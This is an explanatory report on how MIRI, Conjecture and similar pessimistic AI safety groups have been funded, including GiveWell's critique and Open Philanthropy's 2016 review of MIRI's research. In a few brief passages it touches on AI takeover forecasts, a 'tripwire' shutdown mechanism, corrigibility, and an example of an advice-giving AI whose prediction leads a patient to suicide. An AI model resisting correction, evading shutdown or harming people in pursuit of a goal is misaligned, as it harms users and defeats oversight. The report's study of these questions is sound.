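# How the Most Pessimistic AI Safety Organizations Have Been Funded

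## The organizations, their funders and the claim that alarm pays

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people in the field think AI could cause a catastrophe, but the leaders of a few organizations hold that AI more capable than humans will very probably kill everyone unless governments stop its development. The oldest of these organizations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which has relied since 2000 on donations from technology entrepreneurs, cryptocurrency holders, foundations and ordinary supporters. Conjecture, a London company whose founder took a similar view, raised its money from venture investors. The sources of this funding have become part of the argument over AI. Critics say that people are paid to predict doom, while people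 inside the field say that funders prefer moderate, respectable grantees.

Testing those statements requires defining two terms. Alarm means public claims that AI catastrophe is very likely, not just possible and worth preventing. A pessimistic organization is one whose leaders publicly call AI catastrophe the probable outcome on the present course. Because this definition depends on the stated probability, it excludes some very worried people, such as Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps as high as 50 percent without significant extra precautions, and said that the world should probably slow down now. A 50 percent risk is frightening, but it does not make catastrophe the more likely outcome.

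### MIRI and Conjecture

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. Until about 2022, its staff worked mainly on technical research into how to build smarter-than-human AI without a disaster. This included Agent Foundations, a mathematical program on how an idealized agent should reason and decide. MIRI began cutting back its technical research in late 2020 and turned to public communication and policy in 2023. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described the new work as "raising an alarm". The organization is small, and spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in each year from 2019 to 2024.

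In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, warn against building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If anyone builds it with anything like current techniques, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they add that they are not exaggerating for effect. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives the view of its research scientists that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe". In a funding update at the end of 2024, MIRI called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments act together to suspend frontier AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people can still prevent superintelligence from being built. They had not softened their view a year after the book came out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year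 Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the anniversary "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in 2022 as a for-profit company doing research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. According to the EA Forum profile of the company, most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built and released large language models. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk from superintelligence. His forecasts are as bleak as Yudkowsky's. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt (2026), a persistent critic of both men, quotes Leahy as not expecting humanity "to make it out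 of this century alive" and doubting that it would survive the decade. She also says he proposed a 20-year pause in AI development. IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027* summarizes a more recent interview in which Leahy compared people facing a superintelligence to ants facing people.

### Who pays, and what they can ask for

A foundation gives away the fortune of a person, family or company, usually after its staff have looked into the applicant. The dominant foundation in AI safety has been Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a priority area in 2016 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff recommend grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, provides the money. In 2026 Moskovitz also gave in his own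 name. A foundation can ask for plans, budgets and results. It can make a restricted gift, which the grantee may spend only on a stated purpose or after a stated date, or a general support grant, which can go to any of the grantee's work. Its main influence comes from deciding whether to renew a grant, since a group that gets half its income from one foundation has to think about that decision all year.

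Grant funds choose recipients through a panel or a set procedure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of recommenders who compare many applicants. It sometimes offers matching grants, which pay out only as much as other donors give. SFF offered MIRI $1.6 million on those terms in 2025, which left part of the decision to other donors.

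Individual donors don't have to explain why they give. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, wrote in the forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that some donors back a team and let it try strange things, while others want to buy a specific, known product. He said MIRI seeks money only from the first group, and that the second should rightly give it less. A critic in the same exchange listed what effectiveness-minded funders usually ask: which projects worked, how anyone could tell, what each cost, and what could be inferred from past projects about future ones. Sabien named two successes and one failure, and conceded that he could give outsiders little basis for predicting the next project. A donor who gives on these terms is funding MIRI's judgment as a whole, including its pessimism, so it is hard to tell whether the pessimism motivated the gift.

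Equity investors buy a share of a company hoping to sell it for more, and they may also negotiate a board seat or a say in strategy. MIRI is a nonprofit, so it has no shares to sell. Conjecture had shares to sell, and its backers included Nat Friedman and Patrick and John Collison. An investor can think the founder's forecast is nonsense and still like the product, or believe the forecast and see a market for safety tools.

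### The dispute

The best-known version of the charge comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrows economists' distinction between the "Baptists", who supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol wicked, and the "bootleggers", who supported it because they profited from it. Andreessen places professional AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers among the bootleggers. "They are paid to be doomers", he writes, and readers should discount their statements accordingly. He extends the suspicion to anyone who draws a salary or a grant for spreading panic about AI. Money is only one of his three explanations. He also thinks that some AI builders exaggerate the danger to magnify their own importance, and that "AI risk" has become an apocalyptic cult whose members have worked themselves into a frenzy.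 A sincere cultist would keep predicting doom without pay, so the cult explanation weakens the bootlegger one when both apply to the same person. Andreessen's own firm invests in AI companies, so a reader could discount his statements for the same reason.

In *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, on the technology blog Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt described "a well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" (x-risk is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). She calculated that effective altruist funders had put half a billion dollars into it since 2014. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and time, and Moskovitz and Tallinn are among the donors she links to the movement. A year later she raised the estimate to $1.6 billion and described a top-down movement that a few billionaires finance. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate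 AI because of genuine dislike* that by November 2025 President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had cited her research when he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI has "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that the organization supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them. No pessimistic organization would describe its purpose that way. But a spokesperson under political attack has strong reason to sound moderate, so the grants are better evidence. In the same article, Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a different objection, that a risk is no less serious because some rich people think it is serious.

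The totals also cover far more than funding for the pessimists. About $780 million of the $1.6 billion is Open Philanthropy's spending across three broad grant categories, and another $665 million is a single cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Together these make up roughly nine-tenths of the estimate. MIRI spent at most about $46 million from 2019 to 2024, even assuming that every year matched its most expensive one, which is under 3 percent of Weiss-Blatt's figure. The estimate is decent evidence that working on AI risk pays, but it doesn't show whether saying that everyone will die pays better than saying that the risk deserves attention.

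Some of the most useful quotations for the opposing view come from Weiss-Blatt's own *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024), which argues that the movement recruited people with talk of global poverty and then steered them toward AI. But the insiders she quotes were telling each other that AI risk put people off. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face" of effective altruism. The blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter of AI risk charities, thought that same year that advocates should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Jonas Vollmer, who ran a fundraising organization for the movement, said in 2018 that his group put long-term causes first but found it "much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". These remarks compare AI with causes like malaria nets, not pessimistic AI groups with optimistic ones, and they all predate ChatGPT.

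Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum and has recommended grants for SFF, has said that Open Philanthropy avoids groups that could embarrass it. The broad pattern of spending, at least until recently, fits a preference for respectable grantees. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on work urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and it treats campaigning to a mass audience as a change of strategy.

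In its 2024 update, MIRI said that its new strategy might be easier to fund than its research, because the public had heard more about extinction and the case for a halt is simple to explain, but that it might equally be harder. MIRI had two decades of experience with its own donors and still could not predict whether the change would help or hurt its fundraising, so confident claims from outsiders about whether alarm pays deserve some suspicion.

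### Three claims inside one

"Alarm is rewarded" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

**(a) Pessimistic groups receive more than comparable moderate ones.** Larger grants to MIRI or Conjecture than to moderate groups of similar size, age and line of work would support this, especially if the same funder made both decisions in the same round. Smaller grants or refusals would count against it. But comparable groups are hard to find. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND, a large Washington-connected think tank, $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI, and a further $10 million for biosecurity a month later, according to press reporting reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). The AI grant alone roughly equals everything MIRI spent in 2022. But RAND has access to government that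 MIRI lacked, and a funder might pay for that access whatever RAND thought about extinction. Weiss-Blatt notes that Stop AI, a protest group whose slogans include "AI Will Kill Us All", has hardly any money. But it is also a loose group of volunteers with no formal nonprofit, which would make it awkward for a foundation to fund whatever its slogans were.

The Center for AI Safety is also hard to classify. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has put the probability of doom at 80 percent, according to Weiss-Blatt, which makes the center a pessimistic organization under the definition. She says in *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 percent of the center's funds. Yet the center is best known for a short public statement that ranks AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war, in words mild enough for many senior researchers to sign. Its funders could be rewarding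 its alarm or its ability to state a grim view in acceptable language.

**(b) A group's income rises when it becomes more alarming.** Testing this claim means comparing a group with its own past, which keeps its founders, history and reputation roughly constant. MIRI is the natural case because its main activity changed from research to warning. The claim would gain support if MIRI's income rose after the change, and rose faster than at AI safety groups whose message had stayed the same. Income that stayed flat, fell, or peaked before the change would count against it. The comparison with other groups is essential because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, only months before MIRI turned to public advocacy, and interest in AI of every kind rose afterward.

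**(c) Donors give because of the stated level of risk.** Evidence of motive comes from grant write-ups, public explanations and restrictions on what the money may buy. A donor who says he gave because MIRI thinks extinction is likely, or who pays only for spreading that message, supports the claim. Donors who praise a theorem but dispute the forecast are evidence against it, as are investors who wanted a product. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence because foundations write for an audience and private donors often write nothing. When a donor gave nothing during the research years and began giving during the campaign, that timing is also some evidence of motive.

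One of these claims can be true while another is false. A handful of donors might give because of MIRI's pessimism while most of the field's money goes to moderates, which would make (c) true and (a) false. Pessimistic groups could also raise more than moderate ones because they are older or do better research, not because of their forecasts. None of the three claims, even if true, would establish what Andreessen implies about sincerity. A donor who already expects disaster will look for people who agree, and those people may have held the view long before they received the money. The bootlegger charge also requires that a group would lose its income if it lowered its estimate, and that its leaders shape their statements with that in mind.

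### What else could explain a grant or a refusal

Research quality is the most obvious rival explanation. A funder who thinks Agent Foundations is unpromising won't fund it, however its authors rate the risk, and one who admires the research may fund it and ignore their forecasts. The quality of MIRI's work varied. Sabien called Agent Foundations "a slam dunk" but said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing.

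A funder can accept an organization's message but object to how it communicates. Years ago, MIRI adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI, and it does not publish full lists of its outputs and budgets. Critics in the *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* discussion complained about this, and one of them accused Yudkowsky and his colleagues of treating disagreement with contempt. Funding records alone don't show whether a foundation disliked the secrecy, the tone or the pessimism.

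Donors' wealth rises and falls for reasons unrelated to anyone's forecast. Several donors hold cryptocurrency or shares in technology companies, so their gifts can grow in a boom and disappear in a crash. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX in 2022 removed one of the field's largest donors. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile account, says that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, and predicts that the sum will grow with the fortunes of the AI company Anthropic. If donors' growing wealth raises every group's income, a pessimistic group's income will rise too, but not necessarily because of its pessimism.

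Lastly, a group may not need the money. MIRI tries to keep at least two years of planned spending in reserve. Gifts in 2020 and 2021 left it with enough money that it ran no formal fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025, which partly explains low receipts in those years. It planned to ask for donations in 2024, but it spent less than forecast and its investments did well, leaving it on track to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years.

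## MIRI's donors before Open Philanthropy, 2000 to 2015

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses provided the institute's first money. Yudkowsky had met Brian Atkins on an online discussion list for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. The following April, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that donors could now give by check or PayPal and deduct the gift from their taxes.

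How much the couple gave is unclear. They are not in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists lifetime totals to April 2026, but the list includes only donors who gave at least $5,000 and wished to be recognized. Annual totals for the first decade are hard to compare because ProPublica's page of MIRI's tax returns, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, has extracted figures only from 2010 onward.

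The first donors funded an attempt to build superhuman AI as well as warnings about it. One early project was Flare, a programming language intended to help create such a system, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2012 the institute still hoped to develop a "Friendly" AI, one with goals that would be good for people, before anyone else built a dangerous one. A donor could therefore support the institute out of enthusiasm for the technology, a reason that would make little sense today.

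### Thiel, Tallinn and the small donors

Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, began giving to MIRI while Tyler Emerson was executive director, between 2004 and 2009. Thiel offered $100,000 in matching funds for a donation drive in February 2006 and supplied half of a $400,000 match in May 2007, according to *Thiel Foundation*, an unofficial profile by Live Forever Club. Those two gifts make up less than a fifth of the $1,627,000 that MIRI lists as the Thiel Foundation's lifetime total, and the rest is undated. Thiel seems to have stopped giving before 2015, because an earlier copy of MIRI's *Top Contributors* doesn't include his foundation among the donors who had given since then, where its total would have ranked third.

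Thiel's motives are uncertain. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose critique of the institute appears below, had watched Thiel speak at the institute's conferences and thought he disagreed with its views, since he wanted innovation in general to go faster. Karnofsky guessed that Thiel gave because he liked the conference or wanted to encourage ambitious technology. Karnofsky had also looked for a public statement in which Thiel endorsed the institute's specific arguments, and had found none.

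Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, was closer to the institute's position. In a 2011 interview with GiveWell, he quoted a Google AI developer's advice that people building AI should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". He valued the conference as a place to spread these ideas, and he wanted more research on practical safety tools such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut down an AI if it began to behave abnormally. Open Philanthropy later described him as "a major MIRI donor". His personal total reached $1,631,447 by April 2026, almost exactly Thiel's figure. At least $546,000 of it came after 2015, because an earlier donor list that already included nearly $15 million from Open Philanthropy showed his total as $1,085,447.

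Many others gave less. MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its whole history, and its list includes a few early gifts in cryptocurrency. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wanted advocates to stay fairly quiet in public, gave $45,500 and is listed under his surname, Siskind. In 2011 a member of the LessWrong forum who had never donated went through the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and published the results as *SIAI—An Examination*. He concluded that donating was valuable.

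### Essays and a conference

Until 2012 the institute's most visible products were essays and a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on how to reason well, which drew readers to LessWrong. Staff described part of their work to GiveWell (2011) as "evangelism", meaning getting people interested and preparing for a future research team. The operation was cheap. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, and a program housing visiting fellows cost around $15,000 a month.

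The Summit brought in money, but little profit. On its Form 990 for 2011, the institute reported $282,134 in program service revenue (fees for a charity's activities), which made up 30 percent of its income. Most of this probably came from the Summit, because the figure fell to $1,203 in 2013, after the institute had sold the event to Singularity University. Staff told GiveWell that the Summit was only "(slightly) revenue-positive". It was more valuable as a way to meet potential supporters. One of them, Tomer Kagan, became a donor and joined the board.

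The event's speakers and guests included both people who looked forward to superhuman AI and people who dreaded it. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the idea of the singularity, was a prominent supporter of the institute, but Karnofsky understood him to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions rather than on a theory of Friendliness. Because of this mix of views, the early donations are poor evidence that donors reward alarm.

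### GiveWell's critique

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that do the most good per dollar. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he learned of Yudkowsky's ideas that same year and found them "fascinating and fun to discuss". But he wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor to do good (GiveWell, 2010). GiveWell's readers kept asking about it, and in May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) published a long explanation of his view on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it.

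First, he thought the institute's own plan was extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that it had built an AI far more intelligent than humans and given it a "Friendly" utility function, a formal statement of what the system should maximize, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and learn from the results.

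Karnofsky also argued that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool works out which action would score highest and reports the answer, just as Google Maps displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. He believed that very intelligent AI could also run as a tool, and that such a tool could help researchers solve the safety problem, making earlier theories of Friendliness obsolete.

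His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky also criticized the institute's competence. He said it had few impressive endorsements, set itself few tests it could clearly fail, and seemed to believe without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, and that donors who cared about extinction risk could instead use a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable gifts until the donor recommends a recipient.

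This was only partly a refusal to fund pessimism. Karnofsky thought the institute's scenario unlikely, but he also called the reduction of existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and he was more pessimistic than the institute about what would happen if its plan went ahead. He added that he would be extremely wary of an organization with the institute's apparent weaknesses, which included poor bank controls, even if he fully accepted its mission.

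Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, had read a draft of Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He generally agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. In the comments, he described comprehensive changes already under way. The institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and several people now checked them. It had also won court judgments against the two former employees who took the money, but had recovered only several thousand dollars.

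Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that a system that only gives advice needs much the same safety expertise as one that acts, because people may follow advice they can't check. In an example he borrowed from a reader, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system, built to make accurate predictions, replies that the patient will soon die. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Muehlhauser added that safe tools would not remove the incentive to build agents, so even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could build an agent and cause a catastrophe.

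Yudkowsky also wrote in the comments that he had lacked the ability to run the institute, and that others had failed at it too. He said it lasted long enough to hire Muehlhauser because "the funding was available nonetheless and in sufficient quantity". These donors had kept giving through years of weak management, which suggests that they were backing the people and the cause more than any record of results.

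### Giving after the critique

Karnofsky had hoped the institute would either change his mind or improve, and he accepted that it might lose support instead. It didn't lose support. The table gives the contributions the institute reported on its Form 990s, as ProPublica extracted them.

| Year | Contributions | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | GiveWell's first public doubts |
| 2011 | $664,211 | Institute hires Muehlhauser |
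| 2012 | $1,006,055 | Karnofsky's critique; sale of the Summit |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | New name; turn to full-time research |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | Future of Life Institute grant; record fundraiser |

Giving in 2013, the first full year after Karnofsky's critique, was twice the 2011 level. The figures can't show whether it would have grown faster without the critique, or whether donors were responding to the reforms he had encouraged. It is also unclear where the extra money came from, since at this scale one large gift could account for much of the increase.

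After selling the Summit, the institute took the name MIRI in early 2013 and concentrated on mathematical research. That October, its staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky was writing up open problems, others were organizing research workshops, and Paul Christiano was developing a theory of probability and mathematical logic that had come out of one of the workshops. Muehlhauser was also "trying out grant writing to see if that works", according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Without the Summit, spending fell from $1.3 million in 2012 to about $702,000 in 2013, and MIRI ended 2013 with net assets equal to two and a half years of spending at that rate.

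Income doubled while MIRI moved toward technical work. Nothing suggests that its warnings became more pessimistic over the same period. In 2012 Muehlhauser argued publicly that an existential catastrophe was plausible this century, which is a weaker claim than alarm as defined here. The growth is better evidence that donors liked the new management or the research, or that readers of the essays had begun to give.

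### The 2015 fundraiser and the Future of Life Institute grant

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. In January 2015 academic and industry leaders signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk paid for a $10 million research program at the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded.

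MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) reports that MIRI received about $170,000 from that program in 2015. The full grant may have been larger, since the earlier donor list shows $250,252 from the Future of Life Institute. Dozens of research groups, including Bostrom's, shared the program's money, so the grant doesn't show that Musk favored MIRI.

That summer MIRI ran a six-week appeal with several targets. At $250,000 it would add one to three researchers, at $500,000 it would expand to about ten, and at $6 million it would become "a new MIRI", with separate teams taking different approaches to the problem. Soares (2015) reported in *2015 MIRI summer fundraiser* that the appeal raised $631,957 from 263 donors, making it MIRI's largest fundraiser until then. The average gift was about $2,400. MIRI's summer drives over the previous five years had raised about $340,000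 on average. MIRI used the money to hire, and its *Final fundraiser day* (2015) lists Scott Garrabrant, who was finishing a doctorate in mathematics, among the new researchers. A winter drive raised another $351,298 from 175 donors.

MIRI gave outside events much of the credit for the new interest. *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015) opened with Bostrom's book, the open letter and the Future of Life Institute's grants. In it, Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser that year, wrote that a year earlier such questions had been "nearly invisible" in mainstream discussion of AI. A charity asking for money has reason to describe its field as gaining momentum, but less reason to give others the credit. MIRI promised mathematicians, workshops and papers in the appeal, but did not estimate how likely extinction was.

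The timing partly supports the view that attention from the book and the letter helped cause the 2015 increase. Contributions fell 7 percent in 2014, but the book came out halfway through that year and donors may have taken time to respond. Contributions then rose 28 percent in 2015. MIRI's own count for 2015, about $1.3 million, is lower than the figure on its tax return, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Both figures are well above its average of $1 million for the previous five years, but the lower one is about the same as the 2013 total. The new grant and the change in fundraising format also contributed to the increase.

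MIRI's ideas had also contributed to the wider attention. MIRI said that a significant part of the research agenda published with the open letter drew on its work. Years of writing by Yudkowsky and his colleagues had helped create a subject that more prestigious people then made respectable. If this respectability moved donors in 2015, they were responding to endorsement of the problem by Bostrom and the letter's signatories, the kind of support that Karnofsky had found missing three years before.

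Academic institutions were also becoming willing to fund the technical work. MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, won $75,000 from the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Most of it would pay for a postdoctoral researcher on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI that does not resist or deceive people who want to correct its goals. MIRI began 2016 with six full-time researchers and enough money for more than a year. It needed to raise close to $2 million a year by mid-2017 to reach its planned team of about ten. Karnofsky, by then at Open Philanthropy, was about to review its research again.

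## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI and its $500,000 grant

In August 2016, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, Good Ventures gave MIRI $500,000 for general support. MIRI (2016) announced the award a few weeks later as its largest grant to date. Good Ventures' public record of the award, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, mentions Open Philanthropy's "strong reservations" about MIRI's research.

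Open Philanthropy's staff had talked informally with MIRI for years, and those conversations had helped persuade them to make AI risk a priority. They still found MIRI's research hard to judge because it was done outside universities on problems that belonged to no established field, so few people had the background to evaluate it. The staff therefore organized an extensive review. They also published a long account of their reasoning because they expected other donors to want a frank assessment. MIRI's staff read the account before it was published.

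### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, a program officer for scientific research, led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, studied MIRI's research agenda. The published judgments are mainly those of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. Open Philanthropy describes the process step by step on its page about the grant.

MIRI began by sending five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Three were finished papers, one was a draft, and one was a result not yet written up. All five belonged to what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, a part of Agent Foundations. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the goal as an AI design that reliably pursues its objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor newer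 staff in its selection, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Newer work was also less likely to involve Paul Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI and now advised Open Philanthropy.

Four technical advisors took part: Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; Christopher Olah of Google Brain; and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Each of the four written papers got a detailed review from two of them. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. The unwritten result, called logical induction, got no outside review because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote their own assessments.

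Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer, and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. After the reviews were finished, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the technical advisors met for a full day to compare their impressions. Beckstead separately asked MIRI about its management, staffing and budget.

### Two problems in the papers

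One paper dealt with reflective reasoning, a computer system's reasoning about systems like itself. Suppose a program can rewrite its own code, and its designers want it to install a new version only after proving that version safe. The new version will have to check its own successor in the same way, so the original program must show that the new version's proofs are reliable. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the original program cannot show in its own logic that everything the new version proves in that logic will be true.

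Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got around this obstacle by using a series of levels with progressively stronger assumptions. They worked in HOL, a formal logic in which software can check proofs automatically. Each level assumes that slightly more very large infinite sets exist than the level below does, which is enough to justify trusting whatever the lower level proves. A program at level 10 can therefore approve a successor at level 9, which can approve one at level 8, and so on until the levels run out. They also wrote software that produces the necessary proofs.

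Two other papers dealt with logical uncertainty, which arises when someone has all the relevant information but lacks the time to work out what follows from it. For example, nobody knows the googolth digit of pi (a googol is a 1 followed by 100 zeros), although the definition of pi settles what it is. Traditional probability theory usually describes uncertainty due to missing information, such as how a coin will land. It ignores the effort of calculating, so it gives the claim that this digit is 7 a probability of either 0 or 1. A sensible person would say about one in ten, and would make the probabilities for all ten digits add up to 1. MIRI wanted a theory of such guesses because any AI will have to act before it has finished calculating everything that matters.

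Scott Garrabrant, the mathematician MIRI had hired the year before, was the lead author of both papers. "Inductive Coherence", which he wrote with three colleagues, describes an algorithm that estimates the probability of a mathematical statement. The estimate settles as the algorithm runs longer, approaching 1 for statements that follow from the axioms and 0 for those the axioms contradict. The estimates also respect logical connections between statements, so the probabilities of two claims known to be incompatible never total more than 1.

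"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", which Garrabrant wrote with Soares and Jessica Taylor, was about learning from patterns instead. A forecaster predicts the results of many computations, some of which take an extremely long time to finish. If 3 and 5 have come up equally often among the known digits of pi, a good forecaster should consider them equally likely for a digit it has not computed. The paper's main theorem is that a forecaster can eventually do as well as the best possible predictor, if that predictor is among those it consults.

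### What the reviewers found

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper did best in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Its outside reviewer knew of no earlier working system that could support so many levels of reasoning about reasoning, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start a similar project immediately. But nobody had yet tried the method on an actual program that updates itself, and the reviewer could not predict how far it would go in practice.

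One of Open Philanthropy's advisors thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited" about it as safety research. This advisor expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped, so the obstacle described in the paper would probably never arise. The other advisor also doubted that practical AI would run into the problem, but rated the work about as promising as other safety research.

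The reviewers were much less impressed by the work on logical uncertainty. An outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" pointed out that the algorithm's running time grows extremely fast as it refines its estimates, which is a problem for a theory about reasoners with limited time. The reviewer also suspected that no general method could tell a user how close an early estimate was to the final one. The reviewer described MIRI's researchers as "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but admitted to having read their other papers only casually and was enthusiastic about the general area.

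An advisor objected that the paper guaranteed good behavior only in the long run, and that people need to know whether a system that stops and acts after a limited time behaves reasonably. The advisor preferred research like that on Q-learning, a common way to train AI by reward. Researchers had noticed that Q-learning makes systems too optimistic about their situation and devised a correction that also improved performance.

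"Asymptotic Convergence" received the worst reviews. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main theorem and said the result could not yet be considered established, though it could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Another thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The fourth paper, Vadim Kosoy's unpublished draft "Optimal Predictors", received very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish.

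Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It considered the second conclusion particularly tentative, because some advisors thought a version of the research could be valuable if done well. But the advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Deep learning has since produced the leading AI systems, so the scenario they considered least favorable to MIRI's research now looks like the most likely one.

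Open Philanthropy summarized the advisors' impression of the total work in the papers as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in the same time. They were judging a selection that favored newer staff and did not cover everything MIRI had bought with the $1.65 million it spent in 2015, so comparing their estimate with that spending makes MIRI look worse than it should.

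Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the four advisors about MIRI's work. He had thought about these questions the longest, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might see more clearly how the research could help. His past collaboration with MIRI could also explain some of his optimism. Either way, the disagreement made it harder to dismiss the research based on the other reviews.

### Why the grant was $500,000

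MIRI expected to raise between $1.6 million and $2 million in 2016 without Open Philanthropy's help, and to spend about the same. It had about $2.5 million in reserve. Soares, the executive director, said that with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop putting extra time into fundraising. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of the gap between MIRI's finances and that target, and let it hire four to six more full-time researchers.

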